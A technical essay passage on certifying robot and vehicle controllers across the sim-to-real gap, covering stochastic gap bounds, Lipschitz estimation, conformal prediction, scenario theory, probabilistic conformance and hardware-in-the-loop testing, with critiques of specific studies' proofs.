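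All of this assumes that the simulator always does the same thing given the same state and command, but Gazebo can add random sensor noise and motor errors. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran the TurtleBot controller built on the 2024 bound 1,000 times from one starting point, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of the runs.

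Their new bound covers the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. At every sample state and command, they run the simulator 1,000 times and average the results. They fit γ as an upper bound on the gap between this average and the model's prediction, then add the Lipschitz correction and an allowance for the error in the average.

The allowance comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If single results have a variance of at most M, the average of N of them differs from the true mean by δ or more with probability at most M/(Nδ²). For the TurtleBot's position, M = 0.007 and N = 1,000. The paper gives δ = 0.01 m, which would make the probability 0.07, but it reports 0.0028. That figure and the final bound both fit δ = 0.05 m, so 0.01 is probably a misprint. With δ = 0.01 m, the overall guarantee would be 56% instead of the published 95.95%.

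The final bound on the position error is 0.112 m per step. About 0.10 m of this is statistical allowance, 0.01 m is the fitted gap and 0.002 m is the Lipschitz correction. The robot still moves at most 0.01 m per step, so under this bound, too, a disturbance could cancel every movement.

The 95.95% probability applies to a single state and command picked before the data are collected. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality at one point, then takes the worst case over all points. This shows that the bound is unlikely to fail at any given point, but not that it probably holds at all points at once. Similarly, each ticket in a lottery has a small chance of winning even if one of them is certain to win.

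The bound must hold at every point the controller visits. If it can fail at each point with probability 4.05%, the chances add up to more than 100% over a run of 25 steps, which guarantees nothing. Sangeerth and colleagues nevertheless use 95.95% for the whole trajectory.

This gap in the proof probably matters little in practice. An allowance of 0.05 m is about 19 times the standard deviation of the average, so a failure at any grid point is very unlikely unless the noise has extreme outliers. Hoeffding's inequality could also close the gap. Covering the TurtleBot's states at the stated distance takes at least 4.9 million samples, which combine with the 441 commands to give about 2 billion state-command pairs. If every result for one position coordinate falls within a known range of 0.5 m, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,260 repeats per pair to make all 2 billion averages accurate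 to 0.05 m with 95% probability, whereas Chebyshev's inequality would require over 100 billion.

Simulating each pair 1,000 times takes more than 2 trillion steps in total. Sangeerth and colleagues report collecting the data in 8.7 hours on a desktop computer, which would mean almost 70 million steps per second. Because the floor is flat, they may have varied only the robot's orientation and commands, but the theorem as stated requires samples across the whole state space.

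More seriously, a bound on the mean does not guarantee that any individual run is safe. If a robot drives through a gap between two posts, and half its runs hit the left post and half hit the right, its average trajectory still passes through the middle.

The theorem bounds the average next state from a known current state, so it doesn't establish that even the average trajectory is safe. After one random step, the current state differs between runs. Suppose the TurtleBot is equally likely to be heading 60° to the left or 60° to the right. Its average heading is straight ahead, and from that heading the model predicts a full step forward. But in both cases the robot advances only half a step, since cos 60° = 0.5. The average of the runs therefore differs from what the model predicts from the average state, even when the model is exactly right.

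The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, compared with 44 before. This is strong evidence of an improvement from that starting point, but the theorem does not cover individual runs. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee concerns only the average, and they name robustness of the true trajectory as future work. Chebyshev's inequality could be applied to single steps instead, but with a variance of 0.007, limiting the chance of failure to 1% would require an error allowance of 0.84 m per step.

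### Estimating the Lipschitz constants

The covering argument rules out surprises between samples only if the Lipschitz constants are right. For a simulator or a machine without known equations, engineers estimate them from data. The usual method, due to Wood and Zhang (1996), looks for the steepest slope. In the version that Knuth and colleagues use, the steps are:

1. Draw many random pairs of points, and for each pair divide the difference in error by the distance between the points.
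2. Keep the largest of these slopes.
3. Repeat this many times to get a collection of largest slopes.
4. Fit to the collection a type of distribution that has an upper limit, and estimate that limit.
5. Add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit.

The theory behind step 4 gives the distributions that the largest slope can follow as the number of pairs in each batch tends to infinity. Because real batches are finite, Knuth and colleagues' stated probability of overestimating the constant is only approximate. They check that the distribution fits the slopes found so far, but a good fit can't rule out a steep region that the sampled pairs missed.

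The covering argument needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but Keslin (2026) states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that data can give only a lower confidence bound unless every point has been sampled. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise describes the steepest slope among sampled pairs as a lower bound.

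If samples 20 mm apart all miss the cart's bad rail joint, the constant estimated from them is small, and the corrected bound at the joint might be 0.06 m when the true error there is 0.5 m. A constant estimated from the same samples therefore can't rule out such a joint.

If the Mecanum robot's true constants were 5 instead of the estimated value of about 1, its constant bound of 0.135 m could be too low by almost 0.1 m, because the two sampling distances add up to 0.024.

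Noise causes the opposite error, making the estimated slope too high. If two runs from the same point differ by 0.01 m, two points 1 mm apart can appear to have a slope of 10, and closer points an even larger one. Knuth and colleagues note that the estimate may then have no limit. Noise may have affected the Mecanum study, where the estimated constant is 1.03 even though the error should hardly change with position on a flat floor. If noise is the cause, a finer grid won't shrink the correction much, because the estimated slope rises as the spacing falls.

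A constant derived from physics would be safer. A part's stiffness or a motor's maximum force can limit how sharply a machine's response changes. But a machine can respond abruptly when its wheels start to slip, its gears have play or its feet touch the ground, and there may be no useful constant for these cases. Engineers would have to find the states and inputs where this happens and bound the error there separately.

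### From the simulator to the machine

Sangeerth and colleagues described their 2024 bound as having "100% correctness guarantees". Even with perfect Lipschitz constants, the guarantee would only bound the error between the model and a simulator, Gazebo or PyBullet. It applies to the machine only under the further assumption that the simulator closely matches reality.

If one step of the simulator can differ from one step of the machine by up to g, the bound for the machine is γ + g. For example, if dust lets the real Mecanum robot's rollers slip by up to 0.05 m per step and Gazebo does not model the dust, the constant bound must rise from 0.135 m to 0.185 m. The loop may magnify the extra error over many steps.

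The simulated data does not give a value for g. Measuring g at every state and command would require the grid of hardware tests that the simulator was meant to replace. Sangeerth and Jagtap leave real machines to future work, as does the 2026 study.

A gap function computed in simulation still helps engineers find where a simple model fails and reject controllers that rely on the model there. To extend the claim to the machine, they can measure the gap on the hardware and replace the bound at every point with a single bound that holds only with a stated probability.

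## What a finite number of hardware runs can guarantee

Suppose engineers run the real cart N times from random starts in ordinary working conditions. For each run, they compute the largest distance between the cart's position and the model's prediction. They use the largest of these N errors as their bound. A future run may exceed it, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often that will happen.

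Let q be the error that a new run exceeds with probability ε. The largest recorded error is below q only if all N errors are. The runs are independent, so this happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Otherwise the largest recorded error is at least q, and a new run exceeds it with probability ε or less. The bound therefore has

coverage of at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Coverage is the probability that a new run falls within the bound. Confidence is the probability, over the draw of the N runs, that the coverage reaches the stated level. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049, 59 runs give 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If the largest of the 59 errors is 0.2 m, below the cart's 0.3 m margin, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will stay in the safe zone.

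| Coverage | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate takes many more runs than raising the confidence in that bound. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million runs, which at 10 s each is almost a year of continuous driving. Rare faults also take many runs to find. The cart's bad rail joint affects one random step in 700, so engineers need about 2,100 random one-step tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

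The engineers don't need the model to check a single requirement. If the cart stays within 1 m of the centre in all 59 runs, they can draw the same conclusion without comparing the runs with the model. The distance bound is more useful when they add requirements later. If they check 20 new requirements directly against the old recordings, each may fail in a different 5% of future runs. With the distance bound, every requirement that the model meets with enough margin holds in the same 95% of future runs.

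### Ranking a new error among the old ones

Using the largest error as a bound is a special case of conformal prediction. In general, engineers sort the N errors and use the p-th smallest as the bound, where p is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The method requires only that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new error is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. It is no larger than the p-th smallest old error with probability at least p/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

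For 95% coverage, this takes only 19 runs, because p = 20 × 0.95 = 19. So few runs are enough because the 95% is now an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have recorded. The set they did record may give lower coverage, and the confidence that it reaches 95% is only 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. A company that records only one set of runs should therefore ask for the confidence as well as the average.

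*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives the distribution of the coverage for independent runs, which is a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − l and l, where l is (N + 1)ε rounded down. With 1,000 runs and ε = 5%, the coverage lies between about 93.6% and 96.4% for most data sets. With 50 runs and the same ε, the coverage varies much more, and the confidence that it is at least 95% is 72%.

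Qin and colleagues varied the number of runs in their comparison of two vehicle controllers. With 50 runs, they got a distance bound of 0.78, which covered 98.7% of 1,000 new runs. With 3,000 runs, they got 0.71, which covered 95.2%. The small set happened to give a cautious bound, but another set of 50 could have given one that was too low.

Exchangeability is easy to lose without noticing. In another experiment, in which one spacecraft approaches another, Qin and colleagues combined each of 100 random starting states with each of 100 random noise samples, then split the 10,000 runs into 7,000 for computing the bound and 3,000 for testing it. Almost every starting state appears in both parts, so the 97% coverage they measured is weak evidence about a new starting state, for which the sample size is 100 rather than 7,000.

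Fifty-nine runs of one robot support a claim about that robot, but a claim about every robot of the same type needs runs on randomly chosen robots. If the motors warm up during testing and the error grows with temperature, the later runs come from a different distribution than the earlier ones. Plotting the errors in run order can reveal such a trend.

### Fitting several numbers to the same runs

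An uncertainty set usually has several scale factors, and fitting more of them requires more data. Scenario theory, from control and optimisation, gives the exact amount of extra data required.

A test case is a support case if removing it would change the fitted model. The range of disturbances fitted to the cart has one support case, the one with the largest residual. A linear program with d scale factors has at most d support cases, provided that its solution is unique and a technical condition holds. If the model is fitted to n recorded test cases and one new one, at most d of the n + 1 are therefore support cases. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be one, so the probability that the new case is a support case is at most d/(n + 1). The new case can fall outside the model fitted to the other n only if it is a support case, so the average coverage is at least 1 − d/(n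 + 1), which is the formula used for the brake.

For independent test cases, Lützow and colleagues also give the confidence that the coverage reaches 1 − ε:

1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n test cases. With d = 1 this is the formula for the largest error. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, it requires:

| Fitted scale factors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
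|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases needed | 59 | 93 | 124 | 181 | 311 |

The auxiliary variables that explain each recording do not count towards d, even if there are thousands of them. For the simulated pendulum, Lützow and colleagues fitted five scale factors for reachset and trace conformance. With 500 recordings, the formula gives 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

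The formula was tested on 2,400 pendulum models, each fitted to between 50 and 200 recordings. At 99% confidence, up to 24 of the models could have had less coverage than promised, and only five did. The formula is cautious here because it assumes five support cases, while the reachset and trace fits had between 2.2 and 2.7 on average. Engineers can count the support cases after fitting and use a "wait-and-judge" version of the bound that depends on that number.

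Split conformal prediction avoids the penalty for extra scale factors by dividing the data. Engineers fit the shape of the uncertainty set to one part, then use the other to choose a single number that scales the whole set. Only this number counts toward d, so d = 1, but the guarantee rests on only the second part of the data.

Lützow and colleagues compared the two methods with 200 recordings per fit. The reachset model of the quadrotor has 16 scale factors, so fitting them together gives average coverage of at least 92%. Split conformal prediction matches that average with only 12 recordings set aside. But the confidence that coverage is at least 90% is 86% for the joint fit and 72% for the split. The split models covered less than 90% of new recordings in up to 12 of 50 repeats, while the joint fit never did. For the pendulum, the difference was small, with average coverages of 99% and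 97% for reachset conformance. Both methods gave sets of about the same size.

The quadrotor result is partly due to setting aside so few recordings. With 100 set aside and the same average coverage, the confidence would have been 79%, but only 100 would have been left for fitting the shape. The joint fit would still do better, so it seems the better choice whenever the fit is a linear program. For a neural network or another model without a useful limit on the number of support cases, splitting the data is simpler and safer.

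*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes* proves that split conformal prediction is a form of scenario optimisation, and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) relates the guarantees of the two theories. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this connection to calibrate several shape parameters without splitting the data.

The physics-based brake model had six scale factors fitted to six runs, so its guaranteed average coverage was 14%. The confidence formula reduces to ε⁶, so the confidence that the model covers at least half of new runs is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. These figures are too high because Lützow and colleagues fitted the nominal parameters to the same six runs, which the proof does not account for. A model with six scale factors would need 208 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, plus separate runs for the nominal parameters.

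### One-step errors and whole runs

Engineers can record thousands of single steps in the time it takes to make a few dozen runs, and a one-step bound can be used directly in a reachability proof. But covering 99% of steps is a much weaker guarantee than covering 99% of runs. If each step has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, adding these probabilities over a 100-step run (the union bound) limits the chance of a violation only to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Even if the steps were independent, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of runs would stay within the bound throughout.

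To guarantee 95% of 100-step runs in this way, engineers must bring the probability per step down to 0.05%. That takes 5,990 independent one-step samples at 95% confidence. Fifty-nine whole runs contain 5,900 steps, which is almost as much driving. But consecutive steps of one run are rarely independent, since the same gust or warm motor affects many of them. Counting whole runs avoids this problem because it allows any dependence between the errors within a run.

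Engineers can combine the two approaches by making 59 runs, recording the largest one-step error in each, and using the largest of these 59 errors as the disturbance bound in the proof. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of future runs will stay within this bound at every step, so the proof covers them from start to finish. This guarantee applies only to the controller and run length used in the tests.

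A simulator can produce many complete runs with little effort. Curcio and colleagues verified their neural controllers on simulated runs with 99% coverage and 99% confidence, which by the simple formula takes 459 runs without a violation. But coverage is an average over starting states, so it can hide a dangerous region. Their largest region for the quadrotor had 224 times the volume of the mathematically certified region, which made up only 0.45% of it. A controller that failed everywhere in the certified region could still have passed the 99% test on the larger one. They ruled this out by verifying the certified region separately.

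### Measuring the gap on two robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) applied the largest-error rule to hardware. They used a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a shared robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. They modeled both as a unicycle, whose state is a position and a heading and whose commands are a forward speed and a turning rate.

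A walking robot has many more state variables than the unicycle model, so comparing the two requires two maps. One reduces the robot's full state to its position and heading. The other turns a unicycle command into motor commands. For the quadruped, the second map is its existing walking controller, which runs 1,000 times a second. One model step lasts 0.1 s, or 100 steps of the walking controller. The gap is the distance between the model's predicted state and the robot's actual position and heading at the end of a model step.

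To collect one sample, they

1. picked a random position and drove the robot to within 0.1 m of it;
2. recorded the robot's state and picked a random command;
3. applied the command and measured the gap after one model step;
4. kept applying the command for a while, about 1.7 s for the wheeled robot and 1 s for the quadruped, so that the next sample would be nearly independent.

| | Wheeled robot | Quadruped |
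|---|---|---|
| Samples used for the bound | 600 | 100 |
| Coverage per step, with 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Randomised hardware tests of the final controller | 40 | 10 |
| Successful tests | 40 | 10 |

The wheeled robot's largest gap was 0.198. As the theory predicts, this was above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 samples collected from the robot.

They then added a random disturbance, no larger than the measured gap, to every step of the unicycle model and tested controllers on it in simulation. The robot had to reach a goal within 200 steps without hitting obstacles, and for the wheeled robot some of the obstacles moved. They tried at least ten sets of controllers before finding ones that passed with 99% coverage and 95% confidence. Each bad set has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so trying ten makes it more likely that one does. But they later ran the final controllers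 in 20,000 more simulated scenarios, which largely removes this doubt.

Both robots succeeded in every hardware test. Taken alone, 40 successes in 40 independent tests show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 93%, and 10 successes in 10 tests show that it is at least 74%. Akella and colleagues expect higher success rates than these bounds because the controllers also passed many simulated tests on a model that includes the measured gap between simulation and hardware.

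### From the measured gap to a safe run

That expectation needs two further steps, and neither follows from the theorem.

The first is that the controller's states and commands resemble the sampled ones. The 99.5% applies to random positions and random commands, while a controller chooses its commands. Suppose it always drives in the fastest tenth of the speed range, where only 10% of the samples were taken. If all the large errors occur at those speeds, they affect 0.5% of the samples but 5% of the controller's steps. The samples also began just after the robot had reached its target position, apparently from rest. A quadruped in mid-stride may respond differently to a new command, and the unicycle state doesn't include the positions of its legs.

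Even if the distributions match, the coverage guarantee applies to each step separately. Over 200 steps, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure is 200 × 0.5% = 100% for the wheeled robot and 600% for the quadruped.

The second step is to assume that random noise does as much harm as a real error of the same size. This may not hold, because a real error can point in the same direction every time and so build up, for instance if one wheel is slightly too large. Akella and colleagues drew each disturbance independently and uniformly from all those within the gap, so successive disturbances mostly cancelled.

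In the cart example without gusts, two errors that both stay within a one-step bound of 0.21 m can have very different effects. If the error is independent uniform noise, a cart that starts at the centre leaves the safe zone in fewer than 1 in 500 runs of 200 steps, so it would pass a test that requires 99% of runs to be safe. If the error is always 0.21 m to the right, the cart moves towards 5 × 0.21 = 1.05 m and leaves the safe zone after 14 steps in every run.

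A reachability proof closes this second gap because it covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including a constant one. Simulation with uniform noise can't cover every sequence, however many runs engineers make.

The measured gap is also hard to interpret because it combines metres and radians in one number. At its top speed of 0.2 m/s, the wheeled robot moves less than 7 mm in a model step of 0.033 s, so most of the 0.198 gap is probably an error in heading. Taken literally, the noise would shift the modelled robot about 9 cm in each direction per step, which no controller could correct, so the simulations presumably applied the noise in some other way. Separate bounds for position and heading would be easier to use and much tighter.

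The method probably helped to find good controllers, but its guarantee covers only single steps with random commands. The 40 and 10 hardware tests are a stronger basis for claims about whole runs of the final controller.

### When the same input gives different runs

Qin and colleagues call two systems with random behaviour (ε, δ)-conformant if their trajectories under the same random input are at most ε apart with probability at least 1 − δ. Conformal prediction estimates ε from pairs of runs.

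Transferring a guarantee from the model to the hardware then reduces both its margin and its probability. Suppose the modelled cart has a robustness value of at least 0.3 m in 97% of runs, and the real cart stays within 0.2 m of the modelled cart in 96%. By the union bound, both conditions hold in at least 93% of runs, and in those runs the real cart's robustness value is at least 0.1 m.

A limit on probability alone ignores how bad the remaining runs are. Qin and colleagues therefore also define the non-conformance risk, which applies a risk measure to the distance. They use two measures, here at the 95% level:

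- the value-at-risk is the distance that 95% of runs stay within;
- the conditional value-at-risk is the average distance in the worst 5% of runs.

By the theorem, the machine's risk of violating a requirement is at most the model's risk plus the risk of the distance. If the modelled cart's robustness value averages 0.25 m in its worst 5% of runs, and the distance averages 0.2 m in the 5% of runs where it is largest, then the real cart's robustness value averages at least 0.05 m in its worst 5% of runs.

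The proof requires a subadditive risk measure, one for which the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks. Qin and colleagues state that both the value-at-risk and the conditional value-at-risk qualify, but the value-at-risk does not. Suppose the model fails in 4% of runs, and the distance between model and machine is huge in a different 4% and zero otherwise. At the 95% level, neither problem affects the value-at-risk, because each occurs in fewer than 5% of runs. But the machine can fail in 8% of runs, which is enough to raise its value-at-risk. The theorem is sound for the conditional value-at-risk, which Qin and colleagues use in their experiments on the theorem.

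One case study compares two learned controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane through a 180° left turn. The car must stay within 2.25 m of the lane's centre, and the 95% bound on the distance between the controllers' trajectories was 1.88. To transfer the requirement, the first controller would have to stay within 0.37 m of the centre, but the car starts up to 1 m away, so the bound is useless for this requirement. Unlike the F-16 comparison, this one involved a real difference in safety. By the study's risk measure, the first controller met its requirement by 0.31 in its worst runs, while the second missed it by 0.88.

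Qin and colleagues use a stricter definition for inputs that an opponent might choose. It requires the largest distance over all inputs to be at most ε with probability 1 − δ. They place a grid over the inputs, find a conformal bound at every grid point, take the largest bound and add a Lipschitz correction. Their proof has the same gap as the proof for a simulator's average error, because it covers each input separately but not all inputs at once. With 25 grid points, engineers would have to limit the failure probability at each point to 0.2% to have 95% confidence that all the bounds hold together.

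In tests on the two vehicle controllers, this bound had success rates of 99.96% and 100% on two sets of new runs, against a target of 90%. Those runs started from new states, not from the worst state for each draw of the noise, so they don't test the stricter claim.

### Why two identical machines can fail

(ε, δ)-conformance compares pairs of runs, so the result depends on how engineers form the pairs. Suppose a machine's final position is equally likely to be anywhere along a 1 m stretch, and the model has the same distribution. If the two runs in a pair are independent, they end within 0.2 m of each other with probability 2 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 36%. The model therefore fails a test that requires 95% of pairs to be within 0.2 m, even though it matches the machine's distribution exactly. Qin and colleagues prove that this can happen for any ε and δ if the stretch is long enough.

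Two simulators can share their random numbers, so that the same gust hits both carts. Engineers can't repeat the wind in a laboratory, so unless they measure the gusts and feed them to the model, the distance includes the difference between two sets of gusts as well as the model error. The bound is then larger than necessary but still safe, because the transference theorem holds however the two runs in a pair are related.

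If the model's margin comes from a worst-case proof, every run of the verified model has at least that margin, so engineers can compare each hardware run with the closest run the model can produce. This reduces the distance to zero for the perfect model above. They can't do this when the model meets its requirement only with some probability, because always picking the closest run may select unsafe runs too often.

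### Comparing success rates

*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) defines conformance without using pairs. Two systems conform if, for every requirement in a chosen family, the probabilities that each system meets it differ by less than some number c. A typical family is "the engine reaches its working range within t seconds", for every value of t. Two identical machines always conform. Guarantees transfer directly from model to machine. If the model meets a requirement in the family with probability 97% and c is 5%, the machine meets it with probability at least 92%.

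Checking infinitely many deadlines sounds impossible, but a run that meets a deadline also meets every later one. The success probability, as a function of t, is therefore the distribution function of the time the engine needs. The test plots the fraction of recorded runs that have succeeded by each time, one curve per system, and takes the largest vertical gap between the curves. This is the statistic of the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two distributions are exactly equal. Wang and colleagues check instead whether the gap is below c. If the gap is λ after n runs of one system and m of the other, the confidence in the answer is about

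1 − 2 exp(−2(λ − c)² nm/(n + m)).

They applied the test to three pairs of simulations:

| Systems | Compared by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota engine: detailed and simplified models | time for the air-fuel ratio to reach its working range | do not conform |
| Lane keeping: predictive controller and neural networks that imitate it | settling time | large networks conform, a small one may not |
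| Power grid with solar panels: full and simplified models | largest voltage deviation | do not conform |

For the engine models, the gap was 1.00, the largest possible, which means that at some deadline every recorded run of one model had reached the working range and no recorded run of the other had. The test needed between 8 and 39 samples to reject conformance. This result is a useful warning because earlier work had presented the simplified model as representative of the detailed one.

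Confirming conformance takes far more data than rejecting it. With c = 5% and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,480 runs of each system even if the observed gap is zero, and about 9,200 if the gap is 3%. The stated confidence is also somewhat too high, because the proof treats the stopping point as fixed in advance. In fact, the program recalculates the confidence after every batch of runs and stops as soon as it is high enough, so a wrong answer can arise by chance at any of several checks. This hardly matters with a gap of 1.00, but it could matter when the gap is close to c.

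Qin and colleagues object to this task-specific comparison. A car that always passes an obstacle on the left and one that always passes it on the right may both reach their goal 97% of the time, so comparing probabilities is a poor basis for new requirements. For the requirements it does test, the comparison measures the right thing and doesn't penalise a model for failing to predict the wind. On hardware, however, checking the machine directly against the same requirements takes fewer runs, so the method seems most useful for comparing simulators.

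### When conditions change

None of these guarantees covers a machine operating under conditions that differ from those of the tests. Lützow and colleagues state this limit for ConfID. They also point out that engineers may choose test cases to provoke interesting behaviour, but the coverage then applies to test cases chosen that way, not to ordinary use.

If engineers can limit how much conditions in use differ from those in the tests, they can still limit how often the bound fails. Suppose 5% of a brake's test runs take place on wet roads, but 20% of its runs in use do, so wet runs are four times as common in use. If the bound fails in 5% of test runs, in the worst case those are exactly the wet ones, and it fails in 20% of runs in use. In general, if no condition is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, a failure probability of ε in the tests becomes at most cε in use. To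 guarantee 95% coverage in use with c = 4, the engineers need 98.75% coverage in the tests, which takes 239 runs at 95% confidence.

Testing each condition separately takes fewer runs. With 72 wet runs, 72 dry runs and a separate bound for each condition, we can be 95% confident that both bounds cover at least 95% of runs in their own condition. That coverage then holds for any mixture of wet and dry roads.

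Conformal prediction has a version for conditions that vary continuously, such as speed or load. Engineers weight each recorded run by how common its conditions are in use relative to the tests, then rank the weighted errors. This requires knowing the weights, and it assumes that the machine still responds the same way to the same conditions. A worn brake pad violates that assumption even if the roads are the same.

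Weighting the runs can't support a claim about a condition that never occurred in the tests, such as ice when all the runs were wet or dry. If the design has changed and there are no new recordings yet, Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging the uncertainty set by engineering judgement and repeating the safety proof. They acknowledge that this has no statistical guarantee until there are enough runs of the changed system.

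Changing the controller also changes the conditions, as when the robot arm went unstable under its new gains. The weights would depend on how the machine responds to the new controller, which is what the engineers are trying to find out. A statistical claim about runs with that controller therefore needs new runs with it.

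## Hardware-in-the-loop tests and what they validate

Most machines are too expensive or too dangerous to run hundreds of times with an untried controller. Engineers therefore start with tests in which some parts are real and a computer simulates the rest. A test can reveal an error in a part's model only if it includes the real part.

### What is real at each stage

| Stage | Real parts | Simulated parts | Errors the test can reveal |
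|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | none | controller and plant | faults in the controller's design, if the plant model is right |
| Software-in-the-loop | the controller's code, on an ordinary computer | plant, sensors, actuators | programming faults, such as a wrong sign |
| Processor-in-the-loop | the code, on the machine's type of processor | as above | rounding errors, code that runs too slowly |
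| Hardware-in-the-loop | the complete controller computer with its connections | plant, usually also sensors and actuators | late messages, wrong scaling, faulty wiring |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | the vehicle, with its motors, brakes and tyres | some or all of what its sensors detect | errors in the model of the vehicle's motion |
| Full-system test | everything, though engineers may stage the traffic | none | errors in any model, under the tested conditions |

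Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, that a name such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" does not establish which parts of a test are real. For example, in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran vehicle-in-the-loop tests with a small physical car, but the driving software ran on a workstation, so the tests could not show whether an onboard computer would be fast enough.

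The first four stages give no evidence about the plant model. Suppose engineers connect the cart's real controller computer to a simulation of x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w. If the real cart runs away from the centre by 30% per step instead of 20%, steady gusts can push it past 1 m, but the controller will still pass every test on the rig. A more detailed simulation helps only if the extra detail is correct.

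A hardware-in-the-loop test can check a different assumption of the proof, that the controller issues the command −0.4x on time at every step. Engineers record each position the rig sends and each command it receives. Any error in the command counts toward the 0.06 m one-step error that the loop tolerates.

### One cycle of the test

On a typical rig for the cart, one cycle would go as follows:

1. A real-time solver, the program that integrates the plant's equations, advances the simulated cart by one time step. It must finish before the same amount of time has passed on the clock, because the controller does not wait.
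2. A sensor model adds the noise and delay of the real position sensor, and a converter turns the result into the voltage that the sensor would produce.
3. The controller computer turns the voltage back into a number, runs the neural network and sends a command to the motor.
4. The rig reads the command through another converter. An actuator model calculates the resulting force, and the next cycle begins.

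Some rigs include the real motor and use a second motor to load it as the cart would. These rigs can also reveal errors in the actuator model.

Converters are rarely the main problem. A 12-bit converter that covers 3 m rounds the position by at most 0.4 mm, which changes the cart's command by less than 0.2 mm. The solver can cause larger errors. With 1 ms steps, Euler's method, the simplest integration method, makes an undamped 10 Hz vibration grow about sevenfold every second, when its amplitude should stay constant. And if the simulator pauses until the controller replies, the test cannot detect missed deadlines.

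### When the interface changes the result

Every converter, message and solver step takes time. Suppose the simulated cart receives commands calculated from its position d steps earlier:

x(k + 1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.4x(k − d) + w.

The table shows what happens to a cart that starts at rest in the centre under a steady push of 0.14 m per step.

| Delay d (steps) | Furthest position | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
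| 0 | 0.70 m | stays there |
| 1 | 0.71 m | settles at 0.70 m |
| 2 | 1.01 m | settles at 0.70 m |
| 3 | no limit | swings grow wider and wider |

If the rig adds a two-step delay that the machine doesn't have, a safe controller fails the test. If the machine has this delay and the rig leaves it out, an unsafe controller passes.

The interface between a simulation and a real component can be unstable even when the actual system is stable. Suppose a rig simulates a 10 V battery with an internal resistance of 2 ohms and supplies a real 1-ohm heater. In the actual circuit, the heater would get a steady 3.33 V. The rig measures the heater's current, calculates the battery's voltage and applies it one step later, so V⁺ = 10 − 2V. An error of 0.01 V becomes −0.02 V, then 0.04 V, and keeps doubling until the amplifier reaches its limit. Shorter steps make the error double sooner. If the rig moves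 halfway to the calculated voltage at each step, the error halves each time, but the rig then responds more slowly than the actual circuit when the load changes.

To measure an interface's fidelity, engineers can connect its output to its input and send a known signal through it. They record the delay, its variation, and any change in the signal's amplitude. The same delay causes a larger phase lag at higher frequencies, so 10 ms is a lag of 3.6° for a 1 Hz oscillation but 25° for a 7 Hz one. Engineers can then add the measured delay to an ordinary simulation. If the simulation then reproduces the rig's results, they can remove the delay to see how much it affected performance against the requirement.

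Lambertenghi and colleagues timed each component of the small car's setup over 5,000 samples. The simulator took about 12.5 ms per image, the driving software took 15 or 20 ms, and the car received a new command about every 50.5 ms. The tracking system measured a known length of 240 mm with an average error of 0.4 mm. Timing matters more than tracking accuracy here because a car moving at 0.6 m/s travels 3 cm during one extra 50 ms camera frame.

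### A real car that the model contained

The European research project UnCoVerCPS made some of the most thorough comparisons of a verification model with a full-size vehicle. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes tests with a Volkswagen Passat at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The car drove itself at 10 m/s through four manoeuvres, including a lane change and a slalom, each in a gentle and a sharp version. Five runs of each version gave 40 recordings.

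The model treated the car as a bicycle, with one wheel per axle. Engineers fed it the commands sent to the car and looked for disturbances and sensor errors that would reproduce each recording. They also had to model the actuators, because the car's acceleration lagged the requested value with a time constant of about a third of a second. For steering, modelling the lag cut the largest mismatch in one run from over 2° to about 0.5°. A hardware-in-the-loop test with ideal simulated actuators would have missed this lag.

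One set of error bounds explained all 40 recordings, but the bounds were too wide to prove safety because the computed reachable sets did not converge. Hartung and colleagues suspect that the worst combination of the car's sensor and actuator errors could destabilise the real car too.

In *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) then required only reachset conformance and used only the gentle versions. Their model's reachable sets contained all 20 recordings and were at most 0.40 m long and 0.31 m wide. Any model that contained all the recordings would have needed a reachable set at least 0.12 m wide.

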